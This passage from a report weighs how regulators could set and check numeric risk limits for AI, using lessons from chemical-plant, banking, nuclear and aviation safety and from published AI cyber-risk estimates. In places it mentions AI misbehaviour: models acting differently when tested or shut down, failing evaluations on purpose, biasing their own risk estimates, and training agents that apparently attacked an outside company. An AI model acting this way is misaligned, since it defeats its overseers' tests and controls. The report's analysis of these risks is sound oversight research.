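The teams' estimates still differed by a factor of 14,000 for one accident, an ammonia truck breaking away from its loading arm. They ranged from once in 500 years to once in 7 million years. The team with the highest frequency had split the accident into four causes but had data for only one, so its guesses about the other three determined the result. Risk models for AI also divide accidents into steps for which there are no data, so they could go wrong in the same way.

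The table shows how far the contours reached for the five teams with comparable results. Lauridsen and colleagues converted each contour into a circle with the same area.

| Team | Radius of the 1-in-100,000 contour | Radius of the 1-in-a-million contour | House 1,000 m away, under a limit of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 565 m | 1,325 m | Too close |
| 2 | 125 m | 925 m | Allowed |
| 3 | 1,310 m | 1,676 m | Too close |
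| 4 | 545 m | 820 m | Allowed |
| 5 | 530 m | 1,150 m | Too close |

Asking each team for a 95th percentile would probably not have solved the problem. Lauridsen and colleagues recall an earlier exercise in which each team's error range was much narrower than the differences between teams. A regulator who hires one analyst and tests an upper percentile may therefore miss most of the uncertainty. But the teams agreed much better on rankings, and all six that estimated frequencies picked the same accident as the least likely.

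The Dutch government had more direct evidence from a national comparison. RIVM (2002) asked users of five sets of tools to assess a fictitious plant under the national guidelines, which were not yet compulsory. Every participant departed from the guidelines somewhere, because of the software, for convenience or on principle. Their results still mostly fell within a factor of ten, much closer together than in earlier exercises. RIVM did not expect local authorities to notice such departures, and thought further improvement would be difficult unless the guidelines became law.

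A later study suggests that analysts can sometimes agree without using the same model. Gooijer, Cornil and Lenoble (2011), in *An international comparison of four quantitative risk assessment approaches*, applied the British, French, Dutch and Walloon methods to a fictitious liquefied petroleum gas plant. The methods were very different but gave similar safety distances. However, engineers have studied this fuel for decades, and nobody has comparable knowledge of how an AI model might cause a catastrophe.

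### Errors that everyone shares

The disagreement between the ASSURANCE teams was useful to regulators because it showed how little the analysts knew. A single compulsory model would have made the teams agree without adding to their knowledge of the ammonia store.

Suppose ten AI developers all exceed a risk limit, and any risk model has a 20% chance of missing this. If each developer uses its own model and the errors are independent, two of the ten pass by mistake on average. The other eight fail, which gives the regulator a reason to look again at the two that passed. The chance that all ten pass is one in 10 million. If all ten must use the same model, the average number of mistaken passes is still two, but there is a 20% chance that all ten pass and nobody notices.

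The Dutch government finds errors in its model when it replaces it. Before Safeti-NL version 8 became compulsory in 2020, RIVM compared it with the old version in 149 situations. Staatscourant (2020), the Dutch government gazette, reports that the area with building restrictions shrank in two-thirds of them and grew in the rest. Where it grew, planners had been allowing homes too close to the site under the new model's estimates.

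Such corrections can take a long time, and not only for scientific reasons. The ministry delays prescribing some new findings because they could restrict building or mean that existing sites no longer comply. RIVM therefore publishes up-to-date versions of the method alongside the compulsory one and advises people to take the latest knowledge into account. An AI regulator would face similar pressure if a better risk model showed that a system with millions of users was above the limit.

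A compulsory model also affects which safety measures companies pay for. Safeti-NL treats the surroundings of a site as flat and empty, so a wall that would shield the neighbours from a fire does not shrink the calculated risk contour. If an AI regulator's model had no input for, say, monitoring a system's internal reasoning, a developer would get no credit for that monitoring and would spend its money on the safeguards that the model counts.

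### Firms that calculate their own figure

Bank regulation shows what can happen when the regulator prescribes only part of the model. Under Basel II, a 2004 international agreement, a bank could estimate for itself how likely each borrower was to default. Regulators set the formula that turned these estimates into a capital requirement, the amount of shareholders' money the bank must have available to absorb losses. Lower estimates meant a lower requirement, which made lending cheaper.

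German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so economists could compare loans under the old and new rules. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, found that banks systematically underreported risk, and that banks with more to gain underreported it more. In a working-paper version, Behn and colleagues found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' estimates. At that rate, a bank that reported a 1% chance of default would see 1.5% to 2% of its borrowers default.

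A recession can make honest estimates look too low, but it would not explain why the gap was larger at banks that gained more from low estimates. In their 2015 version, Behn and colleagues also report that loans made under the new system had higher default and interest rates but lower capital requirements. The higher interest suggests the banks knew about the extra risk and charged for it.

Behn and colleagues concluded that simpler and more transparent rules would work better. In December 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets the international standards, chose a compromise. It let banks keep many of their own models but introduced an "output floor", which prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its capital requirement, from falling below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard method would give. The committee also set minimum values for some inputs and ended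 the use of banks' own models for operational risk, such as losses from fraud.

An AI regulator could do something similar by letting developers use their own risk models but rejecting any result below, say, one-fifth of what a public model gives. If the public model put a developer's risk at 0.001 per year, the developer could not claim less than 0.0002, which would still exceed a limit of 0.0001.

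AI developers' estimates of catastrophe risk are much harder to check than banks' estimates of default risk. A bank that estimates a 1% annual default rate on 10,000 loans should see about 100 defaults a year, so 150 or 200 would soon attract attention. A developer's estimate could be 100 times too low, and a few years without a catastrophe would not reveal the error.

Jackson and colleagues, whose report draws on a workshop with 22 experts, think developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to present their risks "conservatively", by which they mean as low. In safety engineering, a conservative estimate instead errs on the high side.

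Even honest analysts can produce inconsistent figures if nobody sets standards. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2000), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US campaign group, criticised the NRC for requiring owners to calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the calculations. The Callaway plant in Missouri and the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas have the same design, but the calculated probability that some events would lead to core damage was 10 to 20 times as high at Callaway as at Wolf Creek.

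Part of such a gap could be real, because two plants with the same design can have different staff and maintenance. That explanation works less well for the Watts Bar and Sequoyah plants in Tennessee, which share an owner as well as a design. The owner first calculated that an accident was 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, then recalculated and reduced this to twice as likely. Lochbaum also objected that the calculations assumed plants always met safety requirements, although owners reported more than 1,000 violations a year.

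The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has endorsed an industry standard for probabilistic risk assessments, in Regulatory Guide 1.200, and expects outside analysts to review each plant's model against it. This lets owners model the peculiarities of their own plants, which a single national model would miss. But reviewers need agreement on what good practice is, and there isn't any yet for AI risk models.

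### Two designs for an AI risk model

Jackson and colleagues compare two ways to build a risk model for AI but do not choose between them. Several of these researchers helped develop one or the other.

SaferAI's researchers select representative attack scenarios, defined by who attacks whom and how, and estimate how often each would be attempted, how likely each step is to succeed and how much harm would follow. They take the level of risk without AI from historical data. Experts then judge how much a given score on a capability test would raise each of these estimates. A simulation turns the experts' ranges into a distribution of yearly damage, from which a regulator could take a mean or a percentile. SaferAI has built such models for cyberattacks.

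The other approach, by Krystal Jackson and colleagues, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show what depends on what. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that influence it. The network gives the probability that a threat crosses a limit, and that probability can trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment.

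The four-step attack from the section on best estimates is a small network of this kind. An arrow runs from the AI model's capability, which is either weak or strong, to each step. The analyst needs nine probabilities, one that the AI model is strong and two for each step. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models instead assume their inputs are independent. That assumption made the estimate for this attack 16 times too low. A scenario model can also avoid the error if its simulation uses the same capability for every step.

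Networks become unwieldy as they grow. If a step depends on ten yes-or-no factors, its table needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to supply almost all of them. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they are poorly suited to cases where attackers and defenders react to each other. Scenarios are easier for outsiders to follow, but the result covers only the attacks the analysts selected.

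The Dutch method ignores terrorism and sabotage because their probability is hard to estimate and can change from year to year. Neither type of model can leave out deliberate attacks, because most of the proposed limits on AI misuse concern them. The same difficulty would therefore affect the central part of the calculation.

Workshop participants largely agreed that regulators should expect to need several models. If models with different assumptions give similar results, those results deserve more confidence. Where the results differ, comparing the models shows which assumptions matter. The models may also rank two safeguards in the same order even when their risk estimates differ, much as the ASSURANCE teams agreed on rankings. Such a ranking helps a developer choose between safeguards, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether the risk is below a limit.

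A regulator could prescribe a set of models, but would then have to choose between the mean and the median of their results, as with a panel of experts. Weather forecasters weight their models by how well each has predicted past weather. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, so the weights would also have to come from expert judgement.

The limit would also have to account for how much of the risk the model covers. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods may give lower bounds on the risk, because they include only some of the ways harm could happen. A regulator could tighten the limit to compensate, but nobody knows what share of the risk today's models cover.

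### Who builds the model and keeps it current

Some participants thought developers should have to produce a baseline risk model, which outside evaluators would test, challenge or extend. Others pointed to bodies that set technical standards. They agreed that an organisation that advises a developer should not also audit it. Jackson and colleagues mention assigning evaluators at random, which would stop developers from picking friendly ones.

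A shared public model also raises a secrecy problem that the Dutch method avoids. About 200 organisations, mostly consultancies and regional environment agencies, hold licences for Safeti-NL, according to Internetconsultatie.nl's *Beleidskompasformulier voor internetconsultatie*, a government consultation form. An equally open model of biological attacks could show terrorists which steps are hardest and which defences are weakest. The workshop suggested publishing a model's structure more widely than its numbers. Outsiders could then check which steps the model includes, but only a few trusted bodies could check the probabilities, which developers would have most reason to object to.

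Some researchers want to use language models in place of scarce human experts to estimate those probabilities. A regulator that did this would be relying on the same kind of system whose danger it was trying to measure, and a sufficiently capable system might bias its answers in its own favor.

The hardest part of prescribing a model for AI may be keeping it up to date. The Netherlands prescribed Safeti-NL version 6.54 in 2009, version 8 in 2020 and version 9.2 in 2025. Chemicals such as ammonia behave the same way from one decade to the next, so an old version goes out of date only because scientists learn more. An AI risk model also goes out of date because AI systems change. If the risk from the newest systems doubled every year, a five-year-old model would understate it by a factor of 32, and an 11-year-old model by a factor of about 2,000.

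The workshop participants generally wanted new evidence, and not only a fixed schedule, to trigger updates. Triggers could include the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of one of the risk model's main assumptions. Somebody has to list those assumptions and the evidence for each in advance, then check incident reports and AI usage data for signs that one has failed. Jackson and colleagues also suggest comparing parts of a risk model with trial results, such as studies of how much AI helps novice hackers. A trial can show that an input is wrong, but it cannot confirm the final probability.

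A regulator could also fix in law the structure of the risk model and the rule that converts test scores into probabilities, so that each new AI system gets its own estimate as soon as the developer has tested it. This works only while the tests can tell AI systems apart. Once most systems score close to 100%, the estimate stops rising even if the danger continues to grow. The conversion rule also relies on expert judgement about earlier systems, which can go out of date within months.

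Participants feared that the people who build risk models and test AI systems have too few resources to keep up with new dangers. A regulator that expected to fall behind could at least refuse to accept its own model's output as proof of compliance when a new AI system scored higher than any system the experts had considered. Until the regulator revised the model, the developer would have to make its case in some other way or wait.

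## Can a reasoned safety case take the place of a number?

A regulator whose risk model is out of date needs another way to judge a new system. Aviation regulators have had one for decades, because modern aircraft depend on software whose failure rate nobody can measure.

### One in a billion, except for software

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is the main US guidance on the safety of aircraft systems. A failure is catastrophic if it would kill at least two people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Manufacturers must show that every such failure is "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the working life of all the aircraft of that type. This corresponds to an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour or less, though the FAA may accept a calculated figure up to three times as high.

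The limit of one in a billion per flight-hour comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible hazard to check this was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion hours. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly for 60,000 hours, a failure exactly at its limit has about a 6% chance of ever happening. A hundred such failures would together cause about six accidents.

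The FAA averages over flights to account for aleatory uncertainty. Analysts divide the number of times they expect the failure to occur during the whole fleet's life by the fleet's total flying hours. For epistemic uncertainty, the FAA notes that data on component failures are rarely precise and asks manufacturers to allow for this in "a conservative way", but it doesn't name a percentile.

The FAA requires more than meeting the number. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability, and failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent count as a single failure. Under this rule, an AI developer that relied on two monitors built from the same model would probably have only one safeguard. The FAA also disregards a calculated probability below one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

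For some hazards, the FAA does not ask for a probability. It considers pilots' errors infeasible to quantify. Because emergency evacuations vary so much, it instead prescribes design features or reliability tests for some of the equipment. Software is the most important exception. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the previous version of the guidance, explained that "it is not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" that remain after development and testing.

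Manufacturers instead follow DO-178C, an industry standard for developing airborne software. The number of objectives that software must meet rises with the consequences of its failure, from 26 if the effects would be minor to 71 if they would be catastrophic. For example, engineers must trace the code back to written requirements. At the strictest level, they must also test that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A reviewer can check whether the manufacturer has met each objective without estimating how often the software will fail.

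### Why testing cannot supply the missing figure

The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that software fails when an unusual input reaches a mistake that was there from the start, not because it wears out. Because those inputs arrive unpredictably, the software still has a failure rate, which engineers could in principle measure by running the program and waiting for it to fail.

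If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion, one copy of the software would have to run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it failed. Ten copies running at once would take about 114,000 years on average to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take about 114 years.

A shorter test without failures shows little. If analysts start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and the software runs for t hours without failing, then

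P(no failure in the next s hours) = t/(t + s).

After a year of testing without a failure, the software has an even chance of running another year without one. The chance that it fails on the next ten-hour flight is about one in 900, more than a million times the target.

The limits proposed for AI are in a similar range. One in 10,000 per year is about one in 90 million per hour, only 11 times as loose as one in a billion per hour. Butler and Finelli call any rate below one in 10 million per hour "ultrareliable" and consider testing hopeless for such rates. Running more copies in parallel would help only if the limit applied to each copy, rather than to a developer's total risk across all copies.

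Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. In one, engineers fix each bug they find and extrapolate the fall in the failure rate. One test program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target for a flight control system that receives ten inputs a second, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

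The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. With one input per second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. If the failures are not independent, that chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

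But programmers tend to make the same mistakes. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together so much more often than expected by chance that the researchers rejected independence with 99% confidence. Such an experiment can refute independence for unreliable programs, but it can't confirm independence for extremely reliable ones, because their joint failures would be too rare to observe.

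Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion. They also considered arguments from good engineering practice. Combining several kinds of evidence would justify a stronger claim than any one kind alone, but not a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

Systems that are rarely used can be an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input per day and a test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing could be enough. An AI developer might expect to need a shutdown mechanism only once a year. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the mechanism fails less than once in 10,000 uses would take about 30,000 successful trials in a row, or three weeks at a minute each. The result would hold only if the trials resembled real emergencies, which is doubtful if the model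 being shut down behaves differently when it detects a test.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, warns that standards are unlikely to require measurement because it is not practical in every case, even though it is possible in at least one meaningful case. Engineers who only follow the standard may then miss chances to reduce risk.

Butler and Finelli thought engineers had to choose between accepting less reliable systems and no longer measuring reliability by experiment, and they found neither appealing. Aviation kept the demanding target but gave up measuring by experiment whether software meets it. Its software has a good safety record, but Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, observe that little is known about whether the standards "work". The record could also be partly due to cautious companies, well-trained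 pilots or backup systems.

DO-178C does not explain why meeting its objectives should make software safe. Holloway (2015), in *Explicate '78*, set out to uncover the standard's implicit argument. In a safety case, the developer has to state the argument for safety explicitly.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence consists of test results, data and other records that establish facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

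*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a safety case template for AI-assisted cyberattacks. The template's main claim is that releasing the AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two smaller claims support it, first that the system would not make attackers more effective at known kinds of attack in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and second that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

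Suppose the developer supports the claim about known attacks with a test in which the system failed all 50 simulated break-ins. The developer might argue that real networks are harder to attack than the simulated ones, so a system that fails the test could not help much with a real attack. Without this argument, the test results would show nothing about real attacks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the template for resting its claim about new kinds of attack directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

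The developer then records reasons why the case might be wrong, which safety engineers call defeaters. In this example, the testers may have given the system too little computing time, since models got further in a simulated attack when they had more tokens. A skilled attacker might need help with only one step, so a system that never completes a break-in could still be useful to them. The system might also have failed on purpose.

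For each doubt, the developer can gather more evidence, change the system or weaken the claim. If a doubt remains, the developer has to explain why the remaining risk is tolerable. Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders join the search specifically to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. They suggest prioritizing doubts by how likely they are to be right, how much they would damage the case, and how much work they would take to resolve.

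This method assumes that engineers know what they built. An aircraft maker writes a specification, and its engineers can check each part against it. Nobody writes a specification for everything a large language model can do, and Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover its capabilities after training. Developers also often lack an agreed correct answer to test against, so they may argue only that a system is no worse than an existing one, which may never have been certified. If a business builds a product on another company's model, that model may also change after the business has finished its safety case.

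Feakins and colleagues accept that AI is new but think that AI researchers have copied the name "safety case" without much of the method. In their view, an aircraft is safe to fly because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. Many AI safety cases begin after training and argue mainly that the developer could not find anything wrong with the finished model. Feakins and colleagues want the case to start before training and continue until the developer retires the system. It would cover decisions such as whether to remove dangerous material from the training data.

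### How confident is 95%?

A claim such as "no unacceptable risk" is rarely certain, so a regulator may want to know how confident the developer is in it. Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate this confidence with Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. They assigned probabilities to the parts of a small fragment of the cyberattack case and combined them in two ways.

If every part has to hold for the conclusion to hold, the probability that something is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the doubts about the parts. If the parts are also independent, the probability that they all hold is the product of their probabilities:

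confidence ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ), or, with independence, confidence = (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₙ),

where d is the doubt about a part. The fragment had seven parts. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, the analysts needed 99.3% confidence in each part by either method. If they had been 95% confident in each part, the result would have been about 65% by the sum and 70% by the product.

Barrett and colleagues expect developers to find 99.3% very hard to reach, especially for judgements about future events, and a complete safety case harder still. They found the probabilities difficult to estimate, but trying to do so can improve a case by showing where it is weak.

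For a regulator with a numeric limit, 95% confidence in a safety case may also be too low. A safety case can be wrong in the same way as a risk model, so the calculation from the section on the nuclear regulator's mean applies here. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is zero if the case is sound and 1% if it isn't. The mean yearly risk is then 1% of the probability that the case is unsound.

| Confidence in the whole case | Needed in each of 7 parts | Needed in each of 50 parts | Mean yearly risk |
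|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 99% | 99.86% | 99.98% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 99.986% | 99.998% | 1 in 100,000 |

A safety case held with 95% confidence would therefore leave a risk five times a limit of one in 10,000. It would still pass a test of the 95th percentile, which ignores the 5% chance that the case is wrong.

The calculation is harsh because every part has to hold. Barrett and colleagues suggest that making several different arguments for the same claim might raise confidence. As with a second risk analysis, this helps only if the arguments do not share a mistake, and Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to assume that.

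A developer can also put the probability inside the claim. For example, it could argue that the chance of a system causing more than $1 billion in cyber damage is at most 1% per year. This is a weaker claim than that the system poses no cyber risk, so the developer can be more confident in it. Barrett and colleagues compare this probability and the confidence in the claim to a weather forecast, where a 90% chance of sun is separate from how reliable the forecaster's methods are. A regulator needs both figures, because a developer could claim a very low risk with little reason to believe it.

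Barrett and colleagues also tested a way to get probabilities without human experts. They had language models follow the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see each other's reasons and revise their answers. Using language models makes the procedure easier for outsiders to repeat. But repeating it will reproduce any error the models share, so getting the same estimate again does not show that it is right.

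Another option is to infer the probability from compliance with a standard. Barrett and colleagues give the aviation software standard DO-178C as an example and note that frontier AI has no equivalent. The inference is weak even in aviation, where the FAA adopted a process standard because nobody could estimate the errors left in the software.

### What developers could fail

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues. In September 2026 OpenAI made a statement on safety cases for training runs.

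A safety case for a training run must be ready before the finished model exists, so its evidence cannot include tests of that model. It can include tests of earlier models, limits on what the new model can access, and plans for stopping the run. Barrett and colleagues would call much of this a control argument, which holds that a system could do harm but its developer can prevent it. An inability argument, such as the one about cyberattacks, holds that the system could not do the harm.

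A control argument can fail in ways that everyone can see. If a developer claims that agents in training cannot reach outside computers, one successful connection refutes the claim. A safety case that relied on staff noticing an escape within a day would have failed in July 2026, when OpenAI took at least a week to find that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. A claim that the risks of a training run are "acceptable" has no comparable test, unless the developer also lists the events that would make it stop the run.

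Feakins and colleagues would welcome more attention to training but object to a separate safety case for each stage. Choices during training affect how a model behaves after release. If every team assesses only its own stage, there may be no safety case that covers a danger that develops across several stages.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, use words to rate the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Readers can understand the same words very differently. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A rating such as "very low" might mean one in 100 to one reader and one in a million to another, so a new model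 could be 10,000 times as dangerous as the last one and keep the same rating.

Words can still set a limit if somebody defines them. The FAA's "extremely improbable" would be usable even without its one-in-a-billion figure, because an engineer can ask whether anyone expects the failure in the life of the fleet. A developer could define "very low" in the same way, for example to mean that it does not expect the harm from any of its models while any is in use.

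For a model to be able to fail a verbal rating, the developer would also have to state in advance which rating is too high for release, who assigns it and what evidence would raise it. Otherwise the rating describes the developer's opinion but doesn't commit the developer to anything. Even a serious incident might not contradict a rating of "very low", since unlikely events sometimes happen. The developer could solve this by naming a warning sign that would raise the rating automatically, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to another organisation's computers.

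### A case that can justify anything

The obvious objection to replacing a number with a safety case is that the developer writes the case, chooses the evidence and decides what counts as acceptable. The main claim in the cyberattack template has this weakness because it depends on the word "unacceptable". If nobody has defined that word, a developer could keep making the same argument even if the risk rose tenfold.

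A safety case can be written to confirm a decision already made, which British engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues think AI developers could make this mistake, and they report a similar complaint from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort people's beliefs, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case includes collecting evidence from the start of development, and that Greenblatt's criticism fits the AI version of safety cases better than the original engineering version.

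British nuclear operators also write their own safety cases, but inspectors can compare the operators' risk estimates with published levels, and the law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI developer's safety case has neither check unless a regulator provides it.

Defenders of safety cases can answer that a number with no data behind it is no better. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours because of a shared mistake. Engineers who tested the two side by side for 100 years would have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. They might then assume that versions fail independently and calculate a failure rate of three in 10 billion per hour for a three-version system. That rate would be more than 300 times too low, even though the calculation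 would look rigorous and a century of testing would seem to support it.

A probability of catastrophe from AI would rest on much less than that. This is a reason to distrust the number, but it does not make a safety case without a numeric limit safer. The engineers wrongly assumed independence, and they could have made the same assumption in a written argument. If they had listed the assumption as a doubt, a reviewer could have asked for evidence. A regulator can require a list of doubts for a risk calculation as well as for a safety case.

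For aviation software, the FAA uses fixed objectives instead of an unsupported failure rate or an open-ended argument. An outside body wrote the objectives, and the severity of a possible failure determines which ones apply, so the manufacturer does not decide how much work is enough. Software that misses them does not comply. The FAA has also kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed with them have proved acceptably safe in service, though it warns that the figures mean little without the rest of its guidance. An AI regulator could set objectives in the same way, but it would have to choose them without a comparable safety record.

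Fixed objectives would also limit the freedom that many engineers like about safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety arguments into hard standards because the method lets developers make the argument that suits their system. That freedom is valuable for AI, where a list of objectives could be out of date within a year, but it would also let a developer change the argument after a bad test result. A regulator could keep most of the freedom by letting each developer propose its own claims and the results that would refute them, and approving both before the tests begin. Changing a claim afterwards would require a new approval and new tests.

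## How much does the choice change the verdict on published AI risk estimates?

Two groups have published estimates of AI-assisted cybercrime detailed enough to test the conventions on. Unlike the surveys of catastrophic risk, both estimates divide the harm into parts that a critic can dispute separately. Both measure expected harm in dollars per year, which averages out the chance variation between good and bad years, so a compliance statistic has to summarise only the uncertainty about that average. The limit used below is $1 billion of added harm per year, a reference point that Anterola and colleagues take from the damage figure in California's SB 53.

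### Nine attacks, one human panel

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of attack for SaferAI, from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. For each attack,

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success is also a product of probabilities, one for each step an attacker must complete, such as getting into a network, running code there and moving between machines. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. For attacks without AI, they estimated each factor from crime statistics, case studies and expert review.

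They then asked how the factors would change with an AI model's score on two benchmarks. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. Each expert was told, in effect, that a model could solve a given task and all the easier ones, and estimated how likely a step was to succeed for attackers using that model. Each answer gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. For one attack, each expert had to give 50 such answers.

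SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts covered only one of the nine attacks, in which a gang of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company, steals and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom. They answered twice, with a discussion in between. For the other eight attacks, the researchers prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. They also ran it on the ransomware attack for comparison.

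To combine the answers, a simulation picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Unlike Froolow's simulation, it therefore multiplies the values of an expert who is pessimistic about every step only with each other.

### Which figures are missing

The main text plots the distributions of expected yearly harm for all nine attacks, but it does not give their means, medians or upper percentiles in dollars. The bar charts show the mean with AI divided by the mean without it, and mark the middle half of the distribution. A regulator could not tell from these whether expected harm from the ransomware attack exceeds $1 billion a year on any statistic.

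The choice could still matter for one published result. The mean of the human panel's combined distribution is above the 75th percentile. If the limit were between those two values, the panel's estimate would fail when judged by the mean and pass when judged by the median.

A lognormal curve has this property only if its error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, is above about 9. At that width, the mean is 2.5 times the median. If the median were $0.5 billion, the mean would be about $1.2 billion and the 95th percentile $4.6 billion, so only the median would meet the limit. The lognormal curve is only an illustration, because SaferAI's curves end at a maximum value and mix nine people's beliefs.

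The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), gives an example of the kind of claim it is meant to support. For models above a certain score, "we can be 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". This claim is about the 10th percentile, and on the lognormal curve above it would become true only when the median reached $5.6 billion and the mean $14 billion. Like the cyber-range trigger, it could be used to raise an alarm but not to give permission.

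### Who answers can matter more than the statistic

For the ransomware attack, the human panel's estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as large as the language model's. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. A tenfold gap is wider than the gap between the mean and the median in the illustration, so replacing the experts with the model could change the verdict even if the statistic stayed the same.

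Replacing the human panel with a language model also hides the long tail that makes the choice of statistic matter. The human panel's distribution grew a longer tail as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while the language model's showed no clear pattern. A regulator who saw only the language model's estimates might find the mean and the median close together and conclude that either would do. The long tail matters more now than when the simulations ran in October 2025, because models have become more capable. The best Cybench score was 55% then. By July 2026 models scored about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues had dropped the benchmark as too easy, though BountyBench could still measure progress.

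In two of the nine attacks, large-company ransomware and state espionage, the mean risk fell when attackers gained AI. Murray and colleagues attribute part of this to the language model's estimates, which predicted that current tools would hinder skilled attackers. The rest of the drop arose because the model often gave much narrower ranges than the historical data, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean.

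Their formula for quantities shows how. If a quantity lies between a and b and its most likely value is m, then

mean = (a + 4m + b)/6.

Suppose damage per attack without AI lies between zero and $20 million and is most likely $1 million, which gives a mean of $4 million. The language model then estimates that damage with AI lies between $0.5 million and $3 million and is most likely $1.2 million, which gives a mean of $1.4 million. A regulator who compared most likely values would record a 20% increase, and one who compared means would record a fall of about two-thirds. Both means are calculated correctly, but the two sets of ranges are not comparable.

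An upper percentile would depend on the ranges even more. Murray and colleagues measured how strongly each expert tended to give wider ranges when their best guess was far from everyone else's. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so some outliers were as sure of themselves as the experts in the middle.

Harm in a bad year could exceed even a correct 95th percentile, because the distribution describes uncertainty about average harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts probably handle rare, enormous losses badly, and that decision makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

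### From $500 billion to $68 billion

Anterola and colleagues do publish dollar figures. They start from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this total among ten kinds of attack and estimate the added harm if the public could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through an ordinary paid service.

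For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year at $4 million per success. AI adds 10% more attempts, and 60% of these succeed:

50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion.

The 60% is the model's success rate in the simulated network attack. Adding up all ten kinds of attack gives $67.9 billion a year.

They then multiply by an exposure factor for each way of releasing the model. Public access counts as 1. Publishing the weights counts as 2, because users could copy the model and remove its safeguards. The factor for trusted access, where the company checks who its customers are, runs from 0.001 for low-skilled criminals to 0.09 for states, which could pose as legitimate customers. The factor is about zero for a model that stays inside the company.

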